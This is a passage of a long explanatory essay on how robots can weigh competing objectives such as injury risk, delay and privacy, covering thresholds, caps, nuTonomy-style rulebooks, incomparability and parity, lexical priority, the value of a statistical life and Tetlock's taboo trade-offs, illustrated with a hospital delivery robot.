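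A threshold differs from the slack that planners use to create ties. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give "I need to get there in 30 minutes" as an example of a threshold, and arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time as an example of slack. A threshold also differs from a plain cap when no option meets it. The hospital's robot would have no permitted route under a plain injury cap of 0.05, but with a threshold of 0.05 it would compare the actual injury scores and take B.

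The rule is easy to apply to a table of routes, but robots have trouble learning it. The usual approach adapts Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the long-run value of each action. Tercan and Prabhu describe three ways this approach fails.

Other researchers had already found the first problem, which affects protected objectives that add up along the way, such as a budget for tolls. The agent looks only at future costs and does not track what it has already spent.

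In the second, the agent never reaches its goal. Suppose reaching the goal is the protected objective, worth 1, and each extra step reduces that value by a tenth. With a threshold of 1, only the last move is good enough, so the agent heads straight for the goal and ignores everything else, including squares it should avoid. With a threshold of 0.7, an agent next to the goal can step away from it, because that move is worth 0.81 and still good enough. It can put off arriving forever. In Tercan and Prabhu's maze, using slack instead solved this only if the value fell by more than about 38% per step, and researchers normally choose a much smaller reduction.

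The third failure involves detours in a maze described by Tercan and Prabhu. The maze has four rows of bad squares, severe in the first and last rows and mild in the middle two. A sensible agent would go round the severe squares and walk through the mild ones. No single threshold produces this behaviour, because the value of the goal rises as the agent approaches. A threshold loose enough to allow the first detour allows all the later ones. With slack, allowing the last detour allows all the earlier ones.

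They propose three fixes:

- **Informed targets.** The agent estimates an action's value from what it would really do next, not from the best it could do. This stops the endless postponement, but the estimates can oscillate, and the problem with detours remains.
- **A running total.** The agent treats the money left in its budget as part of its situation. Proofs of convergence then exist, but the number of situations grows, and with several thresholds the designer has to find out which of them the agent can meet together.
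- **Projected gradients.** The agent improves the highest-ranked objective that is still short of its threshold, and removes any part of the change that would harm the objectives above it.

The third fix succeeded in 7 of 10 runs on a maze where the protected objective added up along the way, and in 4 of 10 on a maze where the protected objective was to reach the goal. A run counted as a success if behaviour was satisfactory in 90% of attempts. The same method was the other older one that ran into the obstacle in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. They blame its dependence on thresholds that a designer can set well only with prior knowledge of the rewards. Even when learning succeeds, these methods apply their thresholds to expected totals, so they protect people only on average.

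### Acceptable risk

The best argument for caps may be that people who certify machines already think in terms of limits. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of safety in ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, which is freedom from unacceptable risk. This implies a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and a cap sets that line. A weighted sum has no such line, and a strict ranking with safety first requires every possible reduction in risk, however small.

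Obi and colleagues built a gate of this kind for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model lists the hazards in an instruction and grades each one's severity on a five-step scale from negligible to critical. The gate then applies fixed rules. By default, it rejects an instruction if there is a hazard of at least high severity that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If there is a known way to prevent every hazard and no critical information is missing, the gate lets the robot proceed under conditions that the robot must meet throughout. On 230 test instructions, the gate accepted significantly fewer defective ones than existing systems did, and still accepted most harmless ones. The standard's definition does not determine how much risk is acceptable, though, so a hospital would still have to defend its figure of 0.20.

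Caps also keep any one objective from dominating the decision. Under the strict ranking, the robot chose Route B, which added 8 minutes to the journey to lower the injury score from 0.18 to 0.10. The cap allows a score of 0.18, so the robot can attend to the waiting patient. As with a strict ranking, adding more objectives doesn't weaken the protection.

### When too much is also a failure

Some objectives have both a lower and an upper limit. A robot's warning chime, for example, can be too quiet to hear or loud enough to wake a hospital ward. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that many objectives should work this way. He bases this on *homeostasis*, the process by which living things keep quantities such as temperature and hunger within a healthy range. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink, and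 eating far too much is also harmful.

Pihlakas suggests giving each objective a target and penalising the square of the distance from it. If the target volume for the chime is 55 decibels, the penalty is 25 at 50 or 60 decibels and 100 at 45 or 65. Because the penalty grows faster than the error, the robot gains most by correcting whichever objective is furthest off. An agent can also stop once it has met all its targets. If it is told to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and stops, whereas an agent told to make as many as possible never finishes.

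Pihlakas extends the argument to safety, worrying that an agent with an unlimited safety objective might use all its resources to check that it is perfectly safe. But the comparison with hunger is weaker here, because preventing injuries does harm only through what the robot gives up to do it, and Pihlakas sets the target for people harmed at zero. An agent that cannot reach a target also gives it all its attention, as happened with privacy under the minimax rule. Pihlakas accepts that the agent must sometimes abandon such a target.

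### Where the line falls

Moral philosophy has a similar middle position. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. An absolutist believes that a doctor must never kill one patient to save others, however many there are. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended *threshold deontology*, the view that the prohibition holds only until enough lives are at stake.

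Threshold deontology puts its threshold on the benefit, whereas a robot's cap is on the harm. The hospital's cap of 0.20 applies however urgent the need is, but a threshold deontologist would lift it if a patient were sure to die without the medicine. Both positions have a point at which one way of deciding replaces another, and critics have attacked that point.

One complaint is that the threshold's location is arbitrary, since a thousand lives seems no easier to justify than nine hundred. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* concedes that the choice of threshold for a learning agent "may be somewhat arbitrary". Another complaint is that a tiny difference becomes decisive. In a 2000 article, Larry Alexander pointed out that if the number in danger is one short of the threshold, someone could make the killing permissible by endangering one more person, who would then be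 saved along with the rest.

A robot's cap has the same sharp cutoff. Suppose one hospital route has an injury score of 0.200, within the cap, and a delay score of 0.90, while another has an injury score of 0.201, just over it, and a delay score of 0.05. The robot takes the first and arrives 17 minutes later to avoid a difference in risk too small to measure. Below the cap, it gives too little weight to risk. If one route has injury and delay scores of 0.00 and 0.50 and another has 0.20 and 0.49, it accepts all the extra risk to save 12 seconds.

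Defenders can answer that every speed limit has an edge, and that a line can be useful even if it could reasonably have been a little higher or lower. They can also soften the edge. Suppose that the hospital replaces its cap with a penalty of

200 × (injury − 0.20)²

for scores above 0.20, and adds this to the delay. The route with an injury score of 0.201 now has a penalty of only 0.0002, so the robot takes it and saves the 17 minutes. Among the original four routes, the totals are 2.05 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.50 for D, so the robot still takes D.

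This reply allows trading again. When the injury score is 0.01 over the old cap, a further 0.01 is worth roughly one minute of delay, and when it is 0.05 over, a further 0.01 is worth about four. Pihlakas says the agent can trade such soft constraints "up to a point", and that point depends on the curve. If every route within the old cap took more than 18 minutes, the robot would take Route C, with its injury score of 0.25. A threshold deontologist might approve, because the prohibition gives way when the need is large enough. The soft constraint would not satisfy someone who wanted the cap because they thought no delay could justify that risk.

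A designer can also keep a hard limit by making the penalty grow without bound as injury approaches that limit. The robot then never crosses the limit, and a route just inside it is hardly more attractive than one just outside. But the hospital now has to choose an exchange rate between injury and delay for every level of injury below the limit, when the appeal of a cap was that the hospital had to choose only one number.

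## The view that some objectives cannot be ranked

The hospital can use weights, a strict ranking or minimax to put any two routes in order or call them tied. Some philosophers and engineers think that certain pairs of options can be neither ordered nor called tied, and that a robot's rules should allow for such pairs.

### No common unit

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. Privacy and injury may be like this, since it is hard to say how many glimpses into patients' rooms are as bad as one bruise. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurable values don't always produce incomparable options. A strict ranking of objectives can order every pair of routes without converting delay into injury. And a route that is safer, faster and quieter than another is better whatever units are used.

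Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren use "formal incomparability" only for things that share no value on which they could be compared. For example, the number 54 and the colour green can't be compared in tastiness. Laitinen and Sahlgren think such cases are rare, and they rely on an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so sculptors and composers can be compared in creativity. The difficulty of saying whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative must therefore have another cause.

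### The small-improvement argument

Perhaps Mozart and Michelangelo are simply tied. The usual argument against this asks what happens when one side gets slightly better. In the hospital, Route A takes 4 minutes and has an injury score of 0.30, while Route B takes 21 minutes and has a score of 0.10. They disturb patients equally. Let A+ be a route just like A but 12 seconds faster. An experienced nurse might believe all of the following:

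1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds between them.

No weighted sum can reproduce the nurse's beliefs. With a weight of 4.25 on injury and 1 on the other objectives, A and B both total 1.425, so saving 12 seconds is enough to make A+ the best option. With any other weight on injury, either A or B was already better than the other. Yet someone who is still torn between A and B after careful thought will rarely find that saving 12 seconds settles the choice.

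The argument's weak point is that the nurse may not know which route is better. An exact exchange rate between minutes and injuries could exist without anyone being able to state it. John Broome, another philosopher, suggests instead that the comparison is vague. If we line up churches from the most to the least impressive and compare each one with Stonehenge, some are clearly more impressive and some clearly less. For those in between, it is indeterminate which is more impressive. On all three accounts, a difference between totals of 1.424 and 1.425 is poor evidence that one route is better.

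Chang accepts the argument and adds a fourth relation to the usual three. Two options are *on a par* when neither is better, and a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other but a large improvement would. Route E, which is as fast as A and has an injury score of 0.11, would presumably be better than B. Chang considers A and B comparable because being on a par is one way two options can compare.

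### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, describe a method that can leave some comparisons undecided in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They define a *rule* as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance, and they recommend scores that measure how badly the car breaks the rule. For example, if a speed-limit rule gives a score of 1 for any speeding, a car that has already broken the limit has no reason to slow down, but it does have a reason if the score is the time spent above the limit.

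A *rulebook* is a finite set of such rules with a priority relation between them. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives examples of the three ways in which two rules can be related:

- One outranks the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly.
- They have equal rank, such as staying on the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane.
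- They are unranked, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more, it breaks some higher-ranking rule less. In symbols, *x* is at least as good as *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *r′* that outranks *r*, with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*)

If this holds in one direction only, *x* is better than *y*. If it holds in neither direction, the two plans are incomparable.

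Suppose a fallen branch blocks the middle of a car's lane. The collision rule measures the speed of impact in metres per second. The lane rule measures how many centimetres the car strays over the line, and the curb rule how many centimetres it intrudes on a safety margin beside the curb. Collision outranks the other two, which are unranked. Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician who helped develop rulebooks, uses similar priorities as an example in Iowa State University's article. The scores here are invented:

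| Plan | Collision | Lane | Curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the line | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Far over the line | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Along the curb | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Going over the line breaks the lane rule more than going straight on does, but it breaks the collision rule less. Because the collision rule outranks the lane rule, going over the line is at least as good as going straight on. Going straight on is not at least as good as going over the line, because it breaks the collision rule more and no rule outranks that one. Going over the line is therefore better than going straight on, and by the same reasoning so is going along the curb. Going far over the line is worse than going over it by less, since the two differ only on the lane rule.

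Of the two remaining plans, one breaks the lane rule more and the other breaks the curb rule more. Only the collision rule outranks either of these, and both plans satisfy it completely. Neither plan is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable.

If the car could get past by straying 40 centimetres over the line instead of 50, the new plan would be better than the old one but still not better than going along the curb. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, but here it holds no matter how large the improvement is. A plan that strays one centimetre over the line is still incomparable with one that intrudes 30 centimetres on the curb margin. Under Chang's parity, a big enough improvement would make the improved plan better, so being unranked in a rulebook is a much cruder relation than parity.

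Censi and colleagues prove that rulebooks never produce cycles. Suppose *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, but *x* breaks some rule more than *z* does. Then either *x* breaks that rule more than *y* does, or *y* breaks it more than *z* does. Whichever pair it is, the first option must break some higher-ranked rule less than the second. If the first option in the other pair breaks that higher rule more than the second, it must break a still higher rule less, and so on. Because there are finitely many rules, this process ends at a rule that outranks the original one and that *x* breaks less than *z*. So *x* is at least as good as *z*.

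Leaving two objectives unranked against each other matters less often when both are low in the ranking. In an example by Wongpiromsarn, avoiding collisions comes first and keeping to the lane second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below them and unranked against each other. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. If the car slowed gently, it would hit the pedestrian at about 13 metres per second. An emergency stop and a one-metre swerve would both avoid the collision, but only the stop keeps to the lane, so it is chosen without considering flow or comfort. As with any strict ranking, higher rules with continuous scores will settle most comparisons unless the designer sets acceptable levels for them, which the risk-aware version of the method allows.

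### Weighted sums and strict priority as special cases

If the designer puts all the rules in a single order with no ties, a rulebook compares plans exactly as a strict ranking does. Censi and colleagues let the designer merge two rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding them with positive weights. A rulebook that gives every rule equal rank and merges them all in this way is an ordinary weighted sum.

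Unless the designer merges two rules of equal rank, breaking one less cannot make up for breaking the other more. If the hospital gives its three objectives equal rank without merging any, or leaves them all unranked, only the dominance test applies, and it eliminates none of the four routes.

Other formulas can also merge rules, as long as the combined score always rises when one violation rises and none falls. Plain minimax doesn't meet this condition, as the tie between Routes C and F showed, but adding a small multiple of the total fixes this. Designers can also combine the methods by using weights within each priority level and a strict order between levels.

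### A regulator at the top

Censi and colleagues describe three ways to change a rulebook without reversing any of its existing strict preferences: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse them.

This lets several bodies write one rulebook in turn. In Slutsky's example, the law ranks avoiding harm to people and property highest but doesn't rank the lane against the curb. One manufacturer could rank the lane higher, so that its cars pass the fallen branch along the curb, while another could rank the curb higher and have its cars go 50 centimetres over the line. Both manufacturers' cars would comply with the law, but a car that drove into the branch would not.

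Censi and colleagues think that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after public debate, rather than by engineers. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, and a legislature is unlikely to debate every pair.

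They also show how much a single open priority can matter. Using the planner for nuTonomy's research car, they planned a path past a stationary vehicle under two rulebooks. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. When clearance ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

But nuTonomy's developers settled every priority that the shared specification left open before any car drove, so the car itself had a complete order. A regulator may leave two values unranked because the choice doesn't matter much or because nobody has made it yet, without believing that they are incomparable. Someone who thinks every objective has a correct weight could support rulebooks for these reasons alone.

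*Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026, gives a fuller treatment. It shows that designers can express logical rules ("if a pedestrian is present, always yield"), limits, and quantities to minimise in one rulebook. Wongpiromsarn says in Iowa State's article that, in tests, the team's algorithms efficiently produced plans that respected complex priorities, and that they did better than standard planners in situations where those planners fail. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the advantage was or how common such situations are.

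Wongpiromsarn explains that the algorithms also require rules for which a journey's violation score is the sum of the scores for its parts. Time spent above the speed limit can be added up this way, but the closest distance to a cyclist cannot.

Rulebooks may be most useful after something has gone wrong. Wongpiromsarn proves that if a rejected plan does better than the optimal plan on one rule, the optimal plan does better on another rule that is not lower in priority. An investigator can ask the manufacturer to name that rule. For the car that crossed the line, it would be the curb rule if the rejected plan involved the curb, and the collision rule if it involved the branch.

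### Why parity is hard for robots

Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that Chang may be right about parity, but think this would be a problem for robots. Better than, worse than and equal to are transitive, so a machine can give each option a position on a scale and compare any two options by their positions. Parity is not transitive. Route A can be on a par with B, and B on a par with A+, even though A+ is better than A. A robot therefore cannot sort its options into groups of roughly equal ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that a system learning from human judgements would need data about pairs of options, which they compare to data about who loves whom. This could require many judgements, since a hundred routes form 4,950 pairs.

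Rulebooks suggest that the problem is smaller than this. Their incomparability isn't transitive either, as the car's plans for passing the branch showed, yet the robot can work out which plans are incomparable from three numbers per plan. The hard part for a robot would be learning how big an improvement has to be before people stop being torn between two options. A rulebook avoids that question because it treats no improvement as big enough to settle the choice.

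Laitinen and Sahlgren's other argument is about how to choose between options that are on a par. Chang says people can do this by committing to one. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist can commit to the clarinet, and the commitment itself becomes a reason to keep choosing it, much as a promise creates a reason to do what was promised. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a robot has no will or personal authority with which to create such reasons, so it just ends up doing one thing or the other.

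The robot's designers could commit on its behalf by programming it always to choose P over R, where the two are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that the robot then no longer recognises the choice as hard, and that it will meet new hard choices anyway, such as P against R+, a slightly improved version of R. They also doubt that designers have the standing to make these commitments in advance for other people. Users have standing in their own affairs, but a robot that decides for itself isn't carrying out its user's choice. It could stop and phone the user each time, but it would then be less autonomous.

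This objection is stronger for choices that shape someone's life than for the choice of a corridor. A hospital has the authority to decide how its deliveries travel, and nobody is likely to feel that it has made a personal decision for them by setting a routing policy. A care robot deciding whether to tell a family about a patient's fall is closer to the cases Laitinen and Sahlgren have in mind.

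### People who are torn

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. They prove that if the person is fully rational, the robot will always remain under human supervision. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will remain under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

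Companies commonly train language models by showing people two answers and making them pick one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person who finds the two incomparable may choose at random and choose differently the next time. To a system that assumes everyone can rank everything, this looks like irrationality, and it has less reason to defer to somebody it considers irrational. They conclude that a safe system has to allow for *incomplete preferences*, meaning preferences that leave some pairs unranked. (They also argue that an instruction to shut down should outrank every other task.)

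In the hospital, a nurse who had to pick might choose Route A on Monday and Route B on Thursday. The robot could mistakenly conclude that the nurse is careless, or that the routes are almost equally good and a 12-second difference would decide the nurse's choice. Giving the nurse a third button for "I can't compare these" would prevent both mistakes. This is a good reason to collect better data, but a weaker reason to leave a robot's own objectives unranked, since the hospital could consult its nurses, settle the open cases itself and give the robot a complete ranking.

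### Impossibility theorems

Peter Eckersley argued for incomplete objectives from a different starting point. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, he draws on proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy a handful of attractive principles. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, runs roughly like this:

1. Start with a population in which everyone is very happy.
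2. Make these people happier still, and add a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. This shouldn't make things worse.
3. Replace this population with an equal one of the same size, where everyone is slightly better off than the people who were added. If enough people were added, the equal population should be at least as good.
4. Raise everyone's welfare slightly, which is an improvement.
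5. Everyone's life is still barely worth living, so the original population should be at least as good as this one.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the last population is better than the first, and step 5 contradicts this. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of these principles. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a violation into a machine when people disagree so much about which principle to give up. He argues that the machine should instead treat some of the comparisons as uncertain, by leaving them unranked or attaching probabilities to them.

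He proves that at least two of the principles must be uncertain. Suppose the principles require X to be at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as Z, and Z better than X. If we leave open only the comparison between Z and X, the other two still imply that X is at least as good as Z, so it isn't open after all.

Eckersley had in mind systems that make decisions about many people's lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates medical care, and he thought that self-driving cars had received too much attention in these debates. No such theorem shows that injury, delay and disturbance form a cycle. A weighted sum of the three is consistent, even if people dislike its results. Eckersley conjectured that similar theorems could be proved for other competing goods, such as freedom and knowledge, and researchers have already proved some for fairness. Those fairness theorems might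 apply to a robot that had to be fair to several groups of patients.

### A robot has to do something

When the car reaches the fallen branch, it will go one way or the other, even if its rulebook doesn't rank the two. One response is to complete the order beforehand. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) starts from the result that a designer can turn any rulebook into a complete order without contradicting any of its preferences. The best plan under the complete order is also optimal under the original rulebook, so the robot can always act and never chooses a plan that the rulebook ranks below another available plan.

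Using a strict ranking or an exchange rate to choose between objectives that cannot be ranked brings back the drawbacks of that method, and the robot then behaves as if all its objectives were comparable.

Eckersley lists other things a machine could do when its options are unranked: do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or investigate further. He thinks none of these is ideal but that some will work in any given setting.

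When there is time, the most natural response is to ask a person, who can be held responsible for the decision. This works only if the robot doesn't have to ask very often. If a designer left ten objectives unranked and the scores of any two plans were independent of each other, one plan would dominate the other only if it did better on all ten. The chance that either plan would do so is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so the robot would have to ask about almost every pair. A delivery robot can wait for a nurse to choose between two corridors, but a car approaching a branch needs its instructions in advance.

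Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest considering a simpler answer, which is to accept all the remaining options as good enough and flip a coin. Neither result is a mistake if two routes really are incomparable, but if the hospital just hasn't ranked them yet, a coin flip will result in the worse route half the time.

### Trading down

A robot that moves freely between incomparable options can end up with something worse than it had at the start. Suppose the car plans to stray 40 centimetres over the line. It recalculates and switches to going along the curb, which is no worse. It then recalculates again and switches to straying 50 centimetres, which is no worse than the curb. Each switch was permitted, but the final plan is strictly worse than the first. Decision theorists usually illustrate this problem with a trader who charges a small fee for each exchange, but a robot can encounter it without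 a trader because it may revise its plans many times a second.

The simplest defence is for the robot to keep its current plan unless a new one is strictly better. The car would then never have left its first plan. Since "strictly better" has no cycles, a robot following this policy can never return to a plan it has improved on, as long as the plans' scores stay the same. But the policy favours whichever plan the robot thought of first.

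Alternatively, the robot can keep a record of the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them. The car may then switch to the curb, but it cannot later choose to stray 50 centimetres over the line, because it has already turned down a plan that strayed only 40. The record must also include changes in the world, since the 40-centimetre plan may no longer be possible once another car has moved into the gap. With either defence, two identical cars in the same place may correctly do different things because they considered their options in a different order, so an investigator will also need the record to explain what a car did.

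## Whether any value is beyond trade

Leaving two objectives unranked does not protect either from being sacrificed for the other. Many people who object to trading safety for speed believe something stronger, that no amount of saved time could make up for a person's death. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, meaning that one consideration outranks any amount of another. Once the amounts are large enough, a weighted sum will get some choices wrong if lexical priority holds for even one pair of objectives, and a strict ranking will get some wrong if it holds for none.

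Philosophers have defended the claim on several grounds, and an engineer who took each of them seriously would build a different robot.

### Dignity

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), divides everything of worth into what has a price and what has a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it. Skill at work has a price, so a hospital can replace one porter's labour with another's, or with a robot's. A person has a dignity, which has no equivalent, because a person can act on moral laws they give themselves. Kant concludes that we must never treat anyone merely as a means.

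An engineer might try to put human dignity beyond trade by giving harm to people an infinite weight. But infinity plus infinity is still infinity, so a robot with that weight would rank two deaths as no worse than one. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status rather than an amount of value, and that this status makes someone a person whom our principles of action have to take into account.

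Kant's argument is much clearer about using people than about endangering them. In the *Groundwork*, he explicitly postpones the question of when people may risk their lives to preserve them. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjorndahl, London and Zollman, 2017) addresses the wider problem of how to respect dignity when an act's consequences are uncertain.

### Rights as limits on action

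Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of crossing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a case in which A can stop W from killing three people only by killing B. Nozick holds that A must not kill B, because A's duty is to kill nobody, not to minimize the number of killings.

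Two robots that both rank safety strictly above everything else can act differently, depending on how their designers measure safety. Suppose a loose stretcher is rolling towards three patients, and the robot can stop it only by knocking a visitor into its path. A robot whose top objective is to minimise the number of people injured must knock the visitor over, while one whose top objective is to minimise the number of people it injures itself must not.

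Nozick's reason is the separateness of persons, Rawls's point that different people are not parts of one larger person. The Stanford article replies that a utilitarian doesn't need to believe in a larger person. They can hold that it is rational to reduce the total burden, whoever bears it, and that accepting pain now for one's own later benefit is the special case where only one person is involved.

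Nozick also left some room for trade. He allowed people to cross some of one another's boundaries without consent if they paid proper compensation, and he didn't settle whether rights give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". According to *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), his discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". That criticism seems fair, because the separateness of persons may show that a right should be hard to outweigh, but a right with a high threshold would also be hard to outweigh.

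### Relationships that depend on refusing to trade

Joseph Raz holds that certain relationships are beyond trade. Most people would refuse money to give up a friend, and would be indignant at the offer. Raz thinks this refusal is part of what friendship is, so someone who would consider the offer has a different kind of relationship. He infers that friends must believe that friendship and money are incomparable. Chang (2001) sets out and criticises this argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*.

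Raz accepts that people exchange friendship for money indirectly. Many take a better-paid job far away, knowing that a friendship will suffer, and nobody is outraged. But friends refuse to exchange the friendship directly for money.

Confidentiality in a hospital may work in a similar way. Patients lose a little privacy whenever a robot's camera passes an open door, and a hospital may accept that in exchange for quick deliveries. Selling the recordings would be different, even if the buyer learned no more than the robot's operators already had, because a hospital that is willing to sell its patients' confidences isn't keeping them. A penalty based only on how much other people see of the patient would be the same in both cases, so the designer would need a separate rule against the sale.

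Chang doubts that friends need to believe that friendship and money are incomparable. If I judge that a friendship is worth more than a dollar, I have compared them, and I am still a friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so calling the two incomparable doesn't rank friendship above money.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, finds the same problem in the claim that a death is incomparable with a vast number of headaches. If an act is permissible only if it is at least as good as every alternative, then killing a person to stop the headaches is forbidden, but so is letting the headaches continue. If an act is permissible as long as no alternative is better, then both are allowed. People who appeal to incomparability usually want to say that the killing is wrong and letting the headaches continue is permissible, but neither test gives that result.

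Anyone who wants to protect one value from being traded for another therefore has to hold that the first is better, and Chang offers a way to do so. A close friendship is *emphatically* better than a million dollars if it is better and would remain better however many dollars we added. This claim is about a particular friendship, since Chang's own strained exchanges with a local butcher also count as a friendship but aren't worth more than a million dollars.

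The same thought counts against ranking whole objectives. A broken hip could be emphatically worse than an inconvenient delay even if a grazed knuckle is not. A robot that ranks avoiding injury above avoiding delay gives the grazed knuckle the same priority over delay as the broken hip.

### What a statistical life is worth

Critics of untradeable values point out that we seem to trade lives for smaller goods every day. *Headaches* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of coal miners. We know that some of them will die horribly so that we can heat and light our homes, yet few of us feel obliged to give up electricity. Norcross gives the example of the speed limit. Raising it makes many people's journeys slightly more convenient and kills a few people, yet it is reasonable to think that raising it is sometimes better.

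Governments put a number on such trades, the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual risk of dying. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive $10 million for bearing the risk. In general:

value of a statistical life = extra pay / extra risk of death

Real jobs differ in more than danger, so economists collect wages and death rates for many occupations and use regression to separate the effect of risk from the effects of education, experience, region and other factors. Other studies ask people how much they would pay for a slightly safer car or road. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.2 million per death prevented. At that value, a crash barrier that would prevent one death over its lifetime and had no other benefits would be worth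 building at $12 million but not at $15 million.

The estimates have well-known weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous a job is, or may take it because they have no other offer. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, which lowers the estimates.

A hospital could use such a figure to price its routes. Suppose each trip by Route A has a 1 in 100 million greater chance of killing someone than a trip by Route B, but gets a patient's medicine there 17 minutes sooner. At the department's rate, the added risk counts as 13 cents, and the faster delivery is almost certainly worth more than that.

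### Accepting a risk and selling a life

A defender of untradeable values can accept all of this and still deny that anyone has sold a life. The $13.2 million is the sum of what many people would each pay to avoid a tiny risk. It doesn't follow that anyone would accept $13.2 million to be killed, or that a rich person may pay that sum for the right to kill. A worker who would accept $1,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may refuse any amount to take a 1 in 2 risk.

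Whether people accept a risk also depends on the circumstances of the exchange. A driver who faces more danger under a higher speed limit also gets home earlier. The visitor in the hospital corridor gets nothing from a faster delivery to someone else, so a hospital can't assume that the visitor would accept the same rate of risk for time saved. Chang, discussing Raz, observes that most people wouldn't take a lump sum to be exposed to a known carcinogen, though many accept higher wages for a job that exposes them to one.

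This reply explains why someone can support a higher speed limit without being willing to kill a motorist for everyone else's convenience. It suits Nozick's view especially well, because a constraint against killing leaves open how much risk people may impose. It is a much weaker defense of the claim that one death is a worse *outcome* than any amount of inconvenience. Someone who believes that has no obvious way to approve of the higher speed limit, because more people will die under it.

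Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, turns the point into an argument with two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

If "better than" is transitive, two premises imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. The first is that one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death. This looks safe because the risks would kill five people on average, and if they are independent, the chance that nobody dies is below 1%. The second is that facing such a risk is better than having a day-long headache. This fits how people behave when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, since driving carries a small risk of death.

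The most promising way to resist the argument is to reject its first premise. None of the five million has a complaint nearly as serious as that of the person who is certain to die, and perhaps we should compare complaints one person at a time. But anyone who accepts this must prefer an outcome with about five deaths to an outcome with one.

### Taboo trade-offs

People's reactions suggest that they treat some trades as forbidden. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator. In one story, the administrator could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs, such as equipment and salaries. In another, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get a single liver. Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money a *taboo* trade-off, and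 a choice between two lives a *tragic* one. The study used eight versions in all, which also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

Participants condemned the administrator for keeping the money. They also thought worse of him when he saved the boy after long thought than when he saved him at once. When he had to choose between two boys who needed the same liver, long thought improved their opinion of him. Reading about the taboo choice also made people more willing to help a campaign for organ donation, which the team interpreted as an attempt to cleanse themselves morally.

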